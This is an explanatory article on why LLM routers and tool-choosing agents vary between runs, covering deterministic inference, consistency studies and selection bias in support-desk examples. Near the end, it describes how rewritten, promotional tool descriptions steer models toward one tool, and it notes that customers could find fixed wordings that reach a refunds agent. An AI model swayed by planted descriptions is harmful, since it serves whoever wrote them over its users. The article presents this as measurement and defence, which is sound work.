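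*LLM-42* proposes a method meant to slow only the requests that need reproducible output. The server first generates tokens in the usual fast way, then replays them in a block of fixed size, padded if needed, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the replay produces the same tokens, the server releases them. At the first mismatch, it keeps the replayed token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. This works because mismatches are rare. In tests with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more than half of the requests finished without any discarded tokens.

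With one request in eleven marked as needing a repeatable answer, *LLM-42* generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in normal mode. On a live workload of 12 requests per second, the median response took 2.15 seconds in normal mode, 2.21 seconds with *LLM-42* when 2% of requests were marked, and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request was marked, *LLM-42* was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight bulk workloads and 6% slower in the other. It recomputed at most 11% of tokens in those workloads. In live traffic, where batch sizes fluctuate more, the share was typically above 6%.

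*LLM-42* computes the first output token in a step that is already repeatable, so a router whose whole answer is one token would need no replay. However, the prototype cannot reuse stored computation for the parts of a prompt that many requests share. A router sends the same instructions and agent descriptions with every ticket, so the prototype would have to process them again each time, which other servers can avoid.

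Running the model in float32 is simpler and produced no flips in either study in the table. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that it needs about twice the memory and computation. All these remedies require control of the server, so a desk that calls a commercial model over the internet can't choose the kernels or the number format.

### Training for larger margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to change the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the margin m between the model's two leading tokens fell below a target M:

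penalty = max(0, M − m)

The target margin is twice the bound that contained 99.9% of the measured disturbances. If the margin already meets the target, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. The finished model needs no extra computation to run.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems and compared it with a copy that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. The share of answers that changed at any token between running alone and running in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of flips fell from 197 to 128. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, because training does not change the hardware's rounding. The benefit disappeared when the researchers tested the model on programming problems.

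One side result may be more useful for a support desk. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on relevant text, without the penalty, reduced flips by 22% because the model became more confident. A router trained on the desk's own tickets might gain some consistency in the same way, although the trained models all had fewer than half a billion parameters and none was a router.

The penalty could also reduce accuracy, because it widens the gap between the model's two highest-ranked tokens whether or not the first is correct. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty chose this design after an earlier version that pushed up the correct token created new near ties. The ordinary training objective still rewards correct answers, but if the router ranks refunds slightly above billing for a ticket, the penalty alone would widen that gap even if billing is correct.

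### When the call has changed

Two calls that look the same can differ for reasons other than numerical noise, some of which have much larger effects. For example, a provider may replace the model. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *BiasBusters*, a study of how models choose between tools that do the same job. DeepSeek's choices varied unusually widely between runs for some groups of tools, but the anomaly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with the same settings. They had been calling "deepseek-chat", a general address that always serves the latest version, and one of the runs had taken place after an unannounced update. They discarded the affected results and collected a new set from a single version.

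They noticed because they had run the whole experiment several times and compared the spread. A desk that routes each ticket once would have no such warning if its router started sending some kinds of ticket elsewhere. The developers might blame random variation, particularly if the router samples its choices, as the models in *BiasBusters* did.

The input may also have changed. If the desk's software adds similar past tickets to the prompt, a newly closed ticket can change the search results. If the refunds agent is offline for maintenance, it may drop off the list of candidates. A live database can also affect a later decision. Two runs might both send the ticket to billing, but if a pending charge has settled in between, billing's reports will differ and so may the orchestrator's next decision.

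Hydari and Iqbal recommend testing for these causes by replaying the saved context, including its search results and tool list, and substituting recorded responses for live tools. If the contexts and the model version match and the router uses greedy decoding, numerical noise becomes the likely explanation for any remaining differences. This is less certain with a hosted model, because the provider may change its hardware or software without notice.

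### What a seed controls

At temperature zero the decoder draws no random numbers, so fixing the seed has no effect on the route.

When the router does sample, a fixed seed repeats the random draw but does not fix the probabilities. Suppose the decoder picks billing whenever the draw is below billing's probability, and the seed produces a draw of 0.795. The router picks billing if billing's probability is 0.800, but picks refunds if a different batch lowers that probability to 0.790. Without a fixed seed, this noise would hardly matter, because a probability that varies between 0.79 and 0.81 still sends about 80% of runs to billing.

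Gond and colleagues note that a standard sampling function also does not give repeatable results when the server processes requests in batches. SGLang replaced it with one that derives its randomness from each request's seed, so the same scores and seed always yield the same token.

Setting a seed doesn't stop a database record from changing or a provider from updating its model. Joshi and colleagues write that OpenAI paired its seed setting with a "system fingerprint", a label that helps developers notice when the system behind the model has changed. Even with both features, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output.

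### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that making models deterministic is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and in their view reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what the model is like. They give four reasons. A model that looks reliable on one wording may fail on a paraphrase. Abilities that emerge as models grow can seem absent if testers look only at the greedy answer. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning lose their value if every line is the same. Rare harmful answers go unseen in testing, while an attacker who finds a prompt that works can count on it working again.

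Most of this is an objection to greedy decoding and to testing with a single sample. It applies less to repeatable arithmetic, which is compatible with sampling. A developer with batch-invariant kernels can run a ticket with 20 different seeds, see the distribution of routes and reproduce any of the runs exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate intentional randomness from the accidental kind that servers introduce. The accidental kind is also a poor guide to the model's distribution. If billing has a probability of 80% and refunds 15%, sampling would pick refunds in about 15% of runs, but rounding differences at temperature zero would almost never do so, because the gap between the two probabilities is too wide.

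Testing a router only with greedy decoding can hide how uncertain its choices are. A router that gives billing a probability of 55% makes the same choice as one that gives it 99%, but a small change in the prompt can switch the first one to a different route. Sampling during testing, or logging the probabilities, would show the difference even if the live router uses greedy decoding.

Deterministic routing gives attackers some advantage. If a customer finds a wording that takes a message straight to the refunds agent, the same wording will work every time. Randomness adds little protection, because a customer with a 15% chance per attempt would get through after about seven attempts on average. A rule that billing must confirm the charge before any refund would protect the desk in both cases.

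Joshi and colleagues propose two looser goals than identical output: a stable distribution of answers, and the same meaning or outcome even if the words differ. The second suits a router well, since using slower kernels to make the arithmetic repeatable would be wasteful if runs alternate only between acceptable routes. Repeatable arithmetic is worth more when a route leads to a payment, or when staff have to reconstruct why a particular ticket went where it did.

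Even on a server that repeats its arithmetic perfectly, temperature zero only guarantees the same route for exactly the same context. Two customers with the same complaint rarely type the same words, and their prompts will contain different names, dates and account records, so the model can still send one customer to billing and the other to refunds.

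## Experiments that repeat the same request

Running an agent many times on the same request shows how much its behaviour varies, whatever the cause. Most of the evidence comes from three studies of single agents that choose tools, so it is indirect evidence about routers that choose agents.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Mehta used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one document. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that browse the web and work with files.

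| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs of each task | Temperature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Yagubyan | 6 | 19 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Mehta | 4 | 200 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 | 191 | 5 | 0 where adjustable |

Yagubyan's ten simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, and Mehta's agents search a fixed set of documents, so in both studies the differences between runs come from the model. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any remaining differences would come only from causes such as numerical noise. They couldn't fully exclude other causes, because users can't set the temperature of reasoning models and web pages can change between runs.

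### How the studies measure consistency

Yagubyan's main measure, tool-sequence similarity, compares the order in which two runs call tools. It counts the calls one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. A second measure, argument consistency, compares the calls at the same position in each run, dividing the number of arguments that match by the number of distinct arguments in the two calls.

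For example, an agent at the support desk might handle the same double charge in three ways:

| Run | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up order 4417 | Email the customer "We are checking this" | None |
| B | Look up order 4417 | Email the customer "We'll look into it" | None |
| C | List the account's payments | Look up order 4417 | Email the customer "We are checking this" |

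Runs A and B call the same tools in the same order, so their tool-sequence similarity is 1. Their argument consistency is 0.67, the average of the scores for the two pairs of calls. The first calls match completely and score 1. The emails have the same recipient but different texts, so only one of the three distinct arguments matches and the score is 0.33.

Run C makes three calls, the two from run A and one extra, so its similarity to run A is 0.67. Its argument consistency with run A is zero because the extra call shifts the other two out of position. *GraphACM* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by comparing the actions that runs take from equivalent states.

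If a router makes only one choice per run, tool-sequence similarity is the share of pairs of runs in which the router picks the same agent both times. In the earlier example, where billing has a probability of 80%, this share is about 0.67.

Mehta counts the distinct action sequences in ten runs. This count is easy to understand, but it ignores how often each sequence occurs. A nine-to-one split and an even split both count as two sequences. Mehta classifies a question as consistent if it produces at most two sequences, so a router that sent the same request to billing in five runs and to refunds in the other five would count as consistent.

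Rabanser and colleagues compare results as well as actions. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

With four successes in five runs, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and either five successes or five failures give 1. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result, so a router that alternated between two acceptable agents could score 1.

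An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the correction and says the new formula describes the observed runs instead of estimating a wider population. As a result, its scores tend to be slightly higher than the true consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% has a true consistency of zero, but its score would average 0.2 over many five-run tests.

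### How much repeated runs vary

Across Yagubyan's 1,140 runs, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same procedure but vary in how they carry it out. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an extra call affects argument consistency much more than sequence similarity, and a harmless change to an email's wording lowers argument consistency as much as a wrong recipient does.

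The figures for tools are more relevant to routing. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences in ten runs of a task. Mehta's averages were higher, from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

Rabanser and colleagues found that when agents repeat a task, the mix of actions they take is more consistent than the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". On Princeton's dashboard, the 15 agents score between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix of actions and between 0.58 and 0.78 for their order. The researchers attribute this gap to unstable planning, but runs of different lengths would also produce one. If one run searches and then reads a page, and another goes through that sequence twice, the mix is identical but the order score is 0.5.

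The order score uses the same formula as tool-sequence similarity. Yagubyan's average of 0.87 is higher than the order score of any of the 15 agents, even though Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 and Rabanser and colleagues used zero where they could. The most likely reason is that the office tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged three tool calls.

A single model's consistency also varies with the type of task. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.82 for consistency in their order, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model puts its overall consistency, which combines results, actions and costs, at 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. The work of a router that makes one choice from a short list is probably closer to τ-bench's customer-service tasks,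 and that of an orchestrator solving an open-ended problem is probably closer to GAIA.

In a smaller test, Mehta varied the temperature on 20 questions with five runs each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 distinct sequences, GPT-5 averaged 1.4, and Llama averaged 2.3. At 0.7, the averages ranged from 1.6 to 3.3. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the two settings, which is consistent with temperature mainly affecting how often a choice repeats. But the older GPT-4o, which Mehta tested separately, was nine percentage points more accurate at temperature zero.

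A cloud service can also fail to fully apply the temperature set in a request. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta traced this to the cloud service, which did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences. A desk that moved its router to another provider could see a similar change even if it kept the same settings.

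In earlier results from τ-bench, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs, according to the pass^k figures that Mehta cites. With a 60% chance on every task, it would have completed less than 2% in all eight runs, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer agents also have trouble succeeding repeatedly on difficult tasks. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites the CAR-bench benchmark, in which frontier agents succeeded in all three trials less than half the time in the hardest category.

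### Ambiguous requests

Yagubyan made four of the 19 tasks deliberately vague, including "Get me ready for the investor call." On these tasks, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the others, and argument consistency averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72. The support desk's message about a double charge and a broken app is similarly ambiguous because it allows more than one reasonable first step.

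Yagubyan advises developers to clarify tasks before they consider switching models. That advice relies on the result for arguments, where ambiguity had a clear effect and the differences between models were not statistically significant. For the choice of tools, the model mattered at least as much as ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B had an average similarity of 0.71 and the other five models at least 0.87, so replacing Llama would have raised similarity by at least 0.16, while ambiguity lowered it by 0.10.

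Llama also accounts for part of the ambiguity effect. Its similarity fell to 0.54 on vague tasks, while that of the other models stayed above 0.80. Excluding Llama, the published averages imply a similarity of about 0.84 on vague tasks and 0.91 on the rest. Neither gap is precise because there were only four vague tasks.

Some variation in routing between repeats of the same request is harmless. For example, when a user asks for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, Yagubyan accepts any strategy that includes checking the calendar. The advice to clarify is harder to follow at the support desk, because a developer can rewrite the router's instructions but not the customers' messages.

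### Where runs diverge

In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing the first two tool calls of each live run with a reference sequence and flagging any run that departs from it.

This check would miss the other 40% of divergences. The figure also doesn't show that early choices are especially unstable, because the tasks were short. If first differences were spread evenly over three calls, 67% would fall in the first two.

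Mehta found that when repeated runs diverge depends heavily on the model. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs diverged early, and 85.8% where they diverged late.

Even so, early agreement was a poor guide to whether an agent would answer correctly. Given one question that an agent got right and one that it got wrong, agreement at the second step would identify the right one between 49% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor that flags unusual first steps might therefore catch few errors, even if it detects many differences between runs. At the desk, it would flag a ticket sent to technical support instead of billing even if both routes were acceptable.

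Across Mehta's four models, questions that took more steps on average also tended to produce more distinct sequences (correlation 0.51). Each extra step is another chance for runs to diverge, although a hard question could also cause both the extra steps and the variation.

### Consistency and correctness

Yagubyan reports that model-task combinations with high tool-sequence similarity were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with low similarity. The groups are split at the median in the text but are the top and bottom thirds in a chart with the same percentages, so their size is unclear. Across all combinations the correlation was 0.32, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

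Part of this link between consistency and accuracy comes from the grading. A run counts as correct only if it calls every required tool. If five of ten runs omit the call that sends an email, those runs fail, and the missing call also lowers the similarity score. Task difficulty, which Yagubyan does not adjust for, could explain more of the link, because a hard task may make an agent both less consistent and less accurate.

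The result also does not show that a run is more likely to fail if it departs from the usual sequence, because Yagubyan compared whole sets of ten runs, not unusual runs with typical ones. If double charges should go to billing but an agent usually sends them to refunds, the unusual runs are the correct ones.

Argument consistency had no significant link to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That fits search queries and email wording, but errors in some other arguments can be serious. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench.

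Mehta examined the effect of difficulty more closely. The table compares questions on which a model produced at most two different action sequences in ten runs with those on which it produced four or more. The last column gives the share of all questions on which a model produced at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Average sequences | Accuracy, two or fewer | Accuracy, four or more | Consistently wrong |
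|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |

To control for difficulty, Mehta sorted the questions by the four models' average accuracy on them. Among the 132 easy questions, the accuracy advantage of consistent over inconsistent questions shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama. It disappeared for Claude, probably because Claude answered more than 90% of easy questions correctly either way. The advantage remained for all four models on the 32 medium questions, but some of those groups had only six questions.

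On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and automatic grading marked 52 of those answers wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct but used a slightly different form of a name, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient grading, all four models were again more accurate when they were consistent, by 9 to 16 points.

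Difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of the link between consistency and accuracy. When Mehta controlled for difficulty as a continuous measure, the link remained statistically significant for every model except Claude.

Consistent errors made up 61% of the errors by Claude, the most consistent model, which was the largest share for any model. The share for Llama was only 25%. Repeated runs rarely reveal these errors, and voting rarely corrects them.

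Conversely, a model can take varied paths and still usually be right. On 38% of questions, Llama produced at least four different sequences, but its most common answer was correct. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which repeated clinical tasks five times, found less such variation in successful runs. Agents sometimes placed different medical orders across runs and got the same benchmark score, but no agent passed all five runs of a task while changing its orders. The paper concludes that its agents failed inconsistently but leaves open whether stronger agents also succeed inconsistently.

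### Larger and newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but consistency improved little.

Some of the apparent consistency of weaker models comes from the formula for outcome consistency. An agent that fails nearly every task has little room to vary. At an average accuracy of 16.7%, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.44, however the successes are spread over the tasks, whereas at 50% accuracy it could be zero. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, and the agent with the lowest outcome consistency is right about half the time.

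The action scores don't have this floor, and their pattern is mixed. The least accurate agent scores lowest for both the mix and the order of its actions, but two other agents, with accuracies of 28% and 44%, score near the top. In Yagubyan's study, tool-sequence similarity was slightly higher for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.1-mini than for GPT-4.1, but the differences were well within the margins of error. A desk could reasonably try a small model as its router, but it would have to check accuracy separately.

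There is some evidence that consistency is a stable trait of a model. Mehta ran the same four models on 50 coding tasks and measured how much the number of steps varied between runs. Claude varied least, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, which was also their order on HotpotQA. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so the result is suggestive.

Testing each question only once can also put models in the wrong order. When Mehta drew one run per question at random, the accuracy ranking of the four models differed from the ranking over all runs 29.3% of the time, partly because some models were close. Llama and Gemini, for example, were only 1.5 points apart. A desk that compared two similar routers by running its test tickets only once would run the same risk.

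Few studies have repeated runs with models released since mid-2026. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) ran an agent for querying company data on Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any Claude model in the three main studies. The agent's success rate over three runs was close to its rate in a single run, so it seldom succeeded by luck. However, the agent also checks its work and finalises answers cautiously, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these precautions from that of the model.

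### Repeated tests of routers

The most direct evidence about a router comes from Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*. The Adobe researchers ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. A router selects the tools and document collections for each question, then an agent plans its searches and writes an answer. The researchers compared every pair of runs on the same question and, if the two answers differed in meaning, looked for the first step where the runs differed.

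The answers differed in 8,092 of about 33,000 pairs of runs. The first difference was in routing in 476 of those pairs (5.9%) and in searching in 43.9%. The most common single cause was the number of searches the agent launched in its first round. In another 18.0% of those pairs, the runs differed only in the final answer.

Gupta and colleagues set aside pairs in which different routes led to equivalent answers, so the 5.9% does not measure how often the route varied. The paper also doesn't count the questions with unstable routes, but the 476 pairs allow a rough estimate. If each affected question had one odd run in ten, it would contribute nine pairs, and the 476 pairs would come from about 53 questions. If each question's runs split evenly between two routes, the pairs would come from about 19 questions. Both estimates assume that a different route always changed the answer, so the true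 number could be higher.

The paper gives four examples of questions with unstable routes, including "what do i do about the error 'Model Quality is poor'?" None of the four names a product, so the router had to infer which documentation to load. This is consistent with Yagubyan's finding about ambiguous tasks, although four examples can't establish the cause. On a few other questions, the router loaded nothing and the agent answered from the model's own knowledge. One of these users had a failed data import and probably needed the documentation.

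In 185 pairs, the two runs followed the same steps but produced contradictory factual claims. For example, one answer was that users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, and the other was that they can, with caution. Even if the support desk's router were perfectly consistent, the billing agent could still give two customers different information about the same charge.

*Skill Roulette* studies a choice that resembles routing by repeatedly testing whether a coding agent loads a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The paper argues that findings about tools don't establish how repeatable this decision is, or whether an agent recovers after loading the wrong skill. The same caution applies to routers, since choosing an agent also affects later decisions. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) tests routers directly, but it rewords each request instead of repeating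 it, so its results reflect sensitivity to wording as well as any random variation.

A router that outputs only a label chooses one option from a fixed list, as a person does when answering a multiple-choice survey question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to predict particular respondents' answers, repeating each prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement among the repeated answers and 0 is no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both questions tested, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. These results suggest that some recent models can repeat a simple choice almost perfectly at a low temperature, and that a model's consistency may differ between questions.

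When a router reasons before choosing, the variation may arise in the reasoning. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) repeatedly gave 26 models the same decision problems in Korean. In one method, the model first sorted the problem into facts, assumptions and value judgements. When the researchers held this sorted version fixed, the decisions hardly varied, so they attribute most of the instability across several turns to how the model sorts the problem. If routers behave similarly, repeated runs on a double-charge ticket would differ mainly in whether the model's notes treat the duplicate charge as a fact or an assumption.

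## Experiments that change the order and wording of the candidates

A router that makes the same choice every time it receives the same input can still choose differently when a developer reorders the candidates or rewords their descriptions. Suppose the support desk's prompt lists the billing agent above the refunds agent, and the router sends "I was charged twice" to billing in all ten test runs. A developer then moves refunds above billing, and the router sends the message to refunds in all ten runs. The first ten runs could not have shown that order affects the choice, because they all used the same list.

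Bias here means a systematic preference for a candidate for reasons unrelated to how well it suits the request. It changes the route predictably when an irrelevant part of the context changes, whereas random variation produces different routes from the same context. Remedies for random variation, such as greedy decoding and voting, can make bias worse. If a router usually picks the first-listed agent because of its position, these remedies tend to make it do so even more often.

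### Measuring bias with interchangeable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias by having models choose among equally suitable tools. They assembled ten groups of five tools from an online marketplace, with every tool in a group doing the same job, such as forecasting the weather or finding the coordinates of an address. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. An unbiased model would choose each tool 20% of the time.

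Seven models each wrote brief reasoning and then chose a tool, at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list of tools by one place each time so that each tool appeared once in every position. That gave 500 choices per group, and they ran the whole experiment three times.

They measured bias with the total variation distance from an even split. If K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, the distance is

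δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Suppose five tools receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the choices. These shares differ from an even 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 80. Half of that is 40, so δ is 0.40, meaning that 40% of the choices would have to move to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, δ can't exceed 0.80, its value when one tool receives every choice.

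The researchers applied the formula once to the shares of the five tools and once to the shares of the five list positions. Three invented routers show how the two results relate to consistency:

| Router | Two runs agree on an unchanged list | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always picks the first tool listed | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always picks the same tool | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
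| Picks at random | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The router with no bias is the least consistent of the three. The real models fell between these extremes:

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
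| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Position mattered most in groups where no tool stood out. Five of the seven models also tended to favour the same tools, so switching between them would not have removed the preference.

Although the models sampled their answers, these averages varied little across the three repeats of the experiment, with standard deviations of 0.022 or less, so the preferences were systematic. But the averages pool many requests, so they don't show how often the route for a single request changed.

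### What drives the preference

Raising the temperature makes the split between tools a little more even. GPT-3.5's average bias fell from 0.350 at temperature 0 to 0.285 at temperature 2, but the tools it chose most often stayed much the same. Rewording the instructions in the prompt changed which tools it chose most often but did not remove the bias.

To find out which text the models relied on, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of it with random characters and used the same distance to compare the new shares with the old. For Gemini, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters (the inputs a tool accepts) shifted the distribution by 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted it by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted it by 0.34. Scrambling the names had a smaller and less predictable effect. The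 results also varied between groups. Swapping the descriptions reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but made little difference in another.

Scrambling the descriptions and parameters to remove their meaning did not make the choices even. Gemini's tool bias rose to more than 0.42, compared with 0.37 in the main experiment. A developer therefore can't make a router neutral by giving it less information about the candidates.

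The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description resembled the requests, but seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation for any model. Training may explain some of the remaining variation. When the researchers trained a small model further on text full of references to one unpopular tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

### A fairer choice that repeats less often

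Their remedy splits what is normally a single decision by the router into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one at random with equal probability. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.34 to 0.11 and position bias from 0.42 to 0.08.

In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, and it kept 89% of all the suitable tools. When exactly two tools were suitable, however, it dropped one of them in 46% of cases, leaving only one suitable tool to choose.

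The remedy makes the choice fairer to providers by making it more random. If a router draws independently from the shares in the worked example (60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%), two runs pick the same tool 42% of the time. If each of the five tools has an equal chance, they do so only 20% of the time. For a router that always picked the first tool on a fixed list, agreement falls further, from 100% to 20%.

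A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first suitable tool in alphabetical order, would restore consistency, but it would also send all the requests to one provider, and δ would return to 0.80. That matters in a marketplace where providers earn money per request, but not at a support desk that owns all its agents. If billing and technical support can both handle a message, the desk loses nothing by always starting with billing, unless billing becomes overloaded.

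A seeded draw can make the choice repeatable and still spread the work evenly. Suppose the desk buys translations from five outside services. A program could sort the suitable services by name, divide the ticket number by five and use the remainder to pick one, with 0 for the first service. Ticket 4417 leaves a remainder of 2, so it goes to the third service. A retry of that ticket goes to the same service, and the tickets overall are spread evenly across all five.

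The seeded draw works only if the filter returns the same list each time. If the filter omits one of the five services on the retry, the program divides by four, the remainder is 1 and the ticket goes to the second service on the shorter list. Saving the first choice with the ticket would prevent the change. A seeded draw also sends two customers with the same problem to different services, which is harmless only if the services are equally good. The filter checks whether a service can do the job, not how well it does it. If one service translates better than the rest, always picking it would serve customers better than an even split. Blankenstein and colleagues did not test either alternative.

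### What a rewritten description can do

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far editing a tool's description could shift a model's choice. They took 258 benchmark requests, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders. The most elaborate edit combined promotional claims with a longer text and an example of use. With this edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of trials and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was 11 to 1.

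The finding that an edit can bring a tool ten times more use comes from these ratios, which compare the edited tool with an unedited one in the same list, not one tool before and after the edit. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%, so each tool would average about 47% over both orders. The edit therefore raised a tool's use by a factor of about 1.6, and the ratio is large mainly because use of the unedited tool fell from 47% to 6%.

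The effect also depends on the model. Across ten models, the tool with the same combination of edits was chosen about three times as often as the original, but OpenAI's o4-mini chose it only slightly more often. With a much simpler edit, o4-mini chose the edited tool almost every time. The share of requests that GPT-4.1 handled correctly with at least one of the two tools stayed at about 81%, so a test of whether requests succeed would not have detected the shift in tool choice.

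### Tests on newer models

Models from 2026 still show strong position bias when the candidates are nearly identical. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each model picked the first one listed in at least 92% of trials.

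The order of the candidates still affects the choice under greedy decoding. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nano and mini pairs of identical listings at temperature zero, and the models chose the first listing about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% to 14%.

The direction of a model's position bias can change from one task to another. In an exploratory test by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In the order-placing task used by Li and colleagues, the same model picked the first tool every time, whether the two tools differed in name or in description. A developer therefore has to test for the bias with the prompt the router will use.

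Li and colleagues changed one piece of text at a time while balancing the order of the candidates. The parameters had the largest and most consistent influence. In one comparison, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. Changing it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, but changing it to "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%. They suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an internal identifier, while the requests contained email addresses. Adding the same explanation to both fields removed the drop.

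Parameters mattered least in the scrambling experiment, but the two results may not conflict, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the explanations of the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed their names and structure. Li and colleagues' newer result could affect a support desk whose handoffs have required fields. If transferring a customer to refunds requires an "order_id" and the customer gives no order number, the router may favour billing for that reason alone.

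### When one candidate is better

Interchangeable tools help researchers measure bias, but they exaggerate its effect on a router whose candidates differ. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for copying in a second recipient. For ordinary requests, the models chose that tool between 45% and 63% of the time and mostly followed list order. For requests to copy someone else, all five models chose it every time, even when it was listed second.

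Models can be just as robust to the order of longer lists. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools, one of which was right for each request. Instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters stayed close to 100% accurate wherever the right tool appeared, though accuracy occasionally fell when a tool with a longer name came last.

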